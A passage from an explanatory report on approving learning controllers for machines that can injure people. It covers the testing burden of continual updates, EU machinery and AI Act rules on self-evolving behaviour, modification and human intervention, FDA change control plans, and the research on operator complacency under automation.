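This works because one certificate, $V = x^2$, covers the whole range. On a plant with several state variables, two gains can each be stable while switching between them makes the plant unstable. Reviewers then need a certificate that holds for every permitted gain, which is more work than approving a single gain. A neural network has too many weights for a simple range like this. Developers can more easily bound its commands with a run-time safety filter, but the filter doesn't check how well the network performs.

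Reviewing every update gives developers the most freedom but requires the most testing. If each new version needs 300 clean runs to show a failure rate below 1%, nightly retraining would require 109,500 runs a year. At ten minutes per run, that is slightly more than two test rigs could complete running nonstop. Wrong approvals would also accumulate. A policy that fails in exactly 1% of runs has a 5% chance of passing the test, so if every update were this bad, about 18 would pass in a year.

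For a machine that can injure someone, the best default is probably to freeze the policy and review occasional updates. Continuous learning makes more sense when only a few numbers can change and a proof covers every value they can take.

### Current rules on evidence, changes and intervention

**Which rules apply.** The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. The EU had also planned to apply the AI Act's full requirements for high-risk systems to machinery, but it dropped that plan in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) instead requires the European Commission to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that manufacturers will not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

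The Machinery Regulation requires a risk assessment before sale. For a machine with "self-evolving behaviour", the assessment must cover the hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the intended evolution of that behaviour, as well as interactions between machines that work together as one. An outside body must assess self-evolving components that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*.

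The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", so it's unclear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before delivery. A learned policy behind a conventional safety filter may also be exempt from the outside assessment, because the filter provides the safety function.

ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers this arrangement. It discusses AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. The testing company Nemko describes the report as guidance with no mandatory requirements (Nemko Digital's *ISO/IEC TR 5469*). Its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements for the same three uses, according to the German standards body's project page (DIN's *Artificial intelligence*). The comment period for a draft of its third part,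 which gives examples, closed in April 2026.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a substantial modification is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain new protective measures. Wear doesn't count, so the manufacturer has to address it through inspection and maintenance instructions. The control system must prevent operators and the machine's own learning from changing settings or rules in ways that could cause a hazard. It must also keep a log of safety-software versions for five years after each upload.

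Both the AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allow a range of updates to be approved in advance. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* exempts changes to a learning system if the provider determined them beforehand and documented them for the first assessment.

The final version of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives medical device makers a similar option. According to the copy published by the consultancy Innolitics, a plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and installing them, and their likely impact. An insulin pump's plan might permit new dosing parameters within fixed limits. As the law firm Ballard Spahr explains in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the manufacturer can then make the covered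 changes without a new marketing application for each.

**Intervention.** The Machinery Regulation requires that people can correct a self-evolving machine at any time to keep it safe. It allows emergency stops only as a backup to other safeguards. The AI Act's oversight rule, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its limitations and monitor its operation. They must also be able to override its output and stop it in a safe state (activeMind.legal).

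Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to products that remain under the full Act. Most systems already on the market by the date that applies to them are exempt until their design changes significantly, which could give a company a reason to postpone improving an old controller.

### Does approval make operators complacent?

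Critics object that operators who trust an approved controller will stop watching it and lose the skill to run the plant, so they will be least prepared when the alarm sounds. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that more capable systems are harder to supervise because accuracy builds trust, and people who trust automation notice fewer of its failures.

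Experiments support the link between reliability and inattention. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people perform two manual tasks in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. In a second experiment, participants had no manual tasks and noticed nearly all the failures.

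Air France Flight 447 shows that even a prompt handover to human pilots can fail. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots took over at once but stalled the aircraft. It hit the sea about four minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

One reply is that the controller's safety shouldn't depend on someone watching. The Machinery Regulation directs designers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. In the vessel example, the fallback cuts the power automatically, and the operator can take an hour to find out why. This reply is convincing for plants that have a safe resting state, but an aircraft doesn't have one, so its crew must be able to fly it.

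Operators can also practise by running the plant by hand on a schedule, rehearsing takeovers in a simulator and responding to planted faults. Planted faults may help, since people in the 1993 experiment paid more attention when they saw the automation fail more often at some times than at others. Instructions to be careful are less promising. Article 14 requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that training and instructions do not prevent it.

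The objection also applies to action-level oversight. A person who has approved 10,000 good commands in a row is unlikely to examine the next one closely. Design-time review at least lets reviewers write down the conditions under which their approval holds. If the alarm shows which condition failed, such as "vessel not full", an operator who hasn't watched the controller for months still knows where to look.
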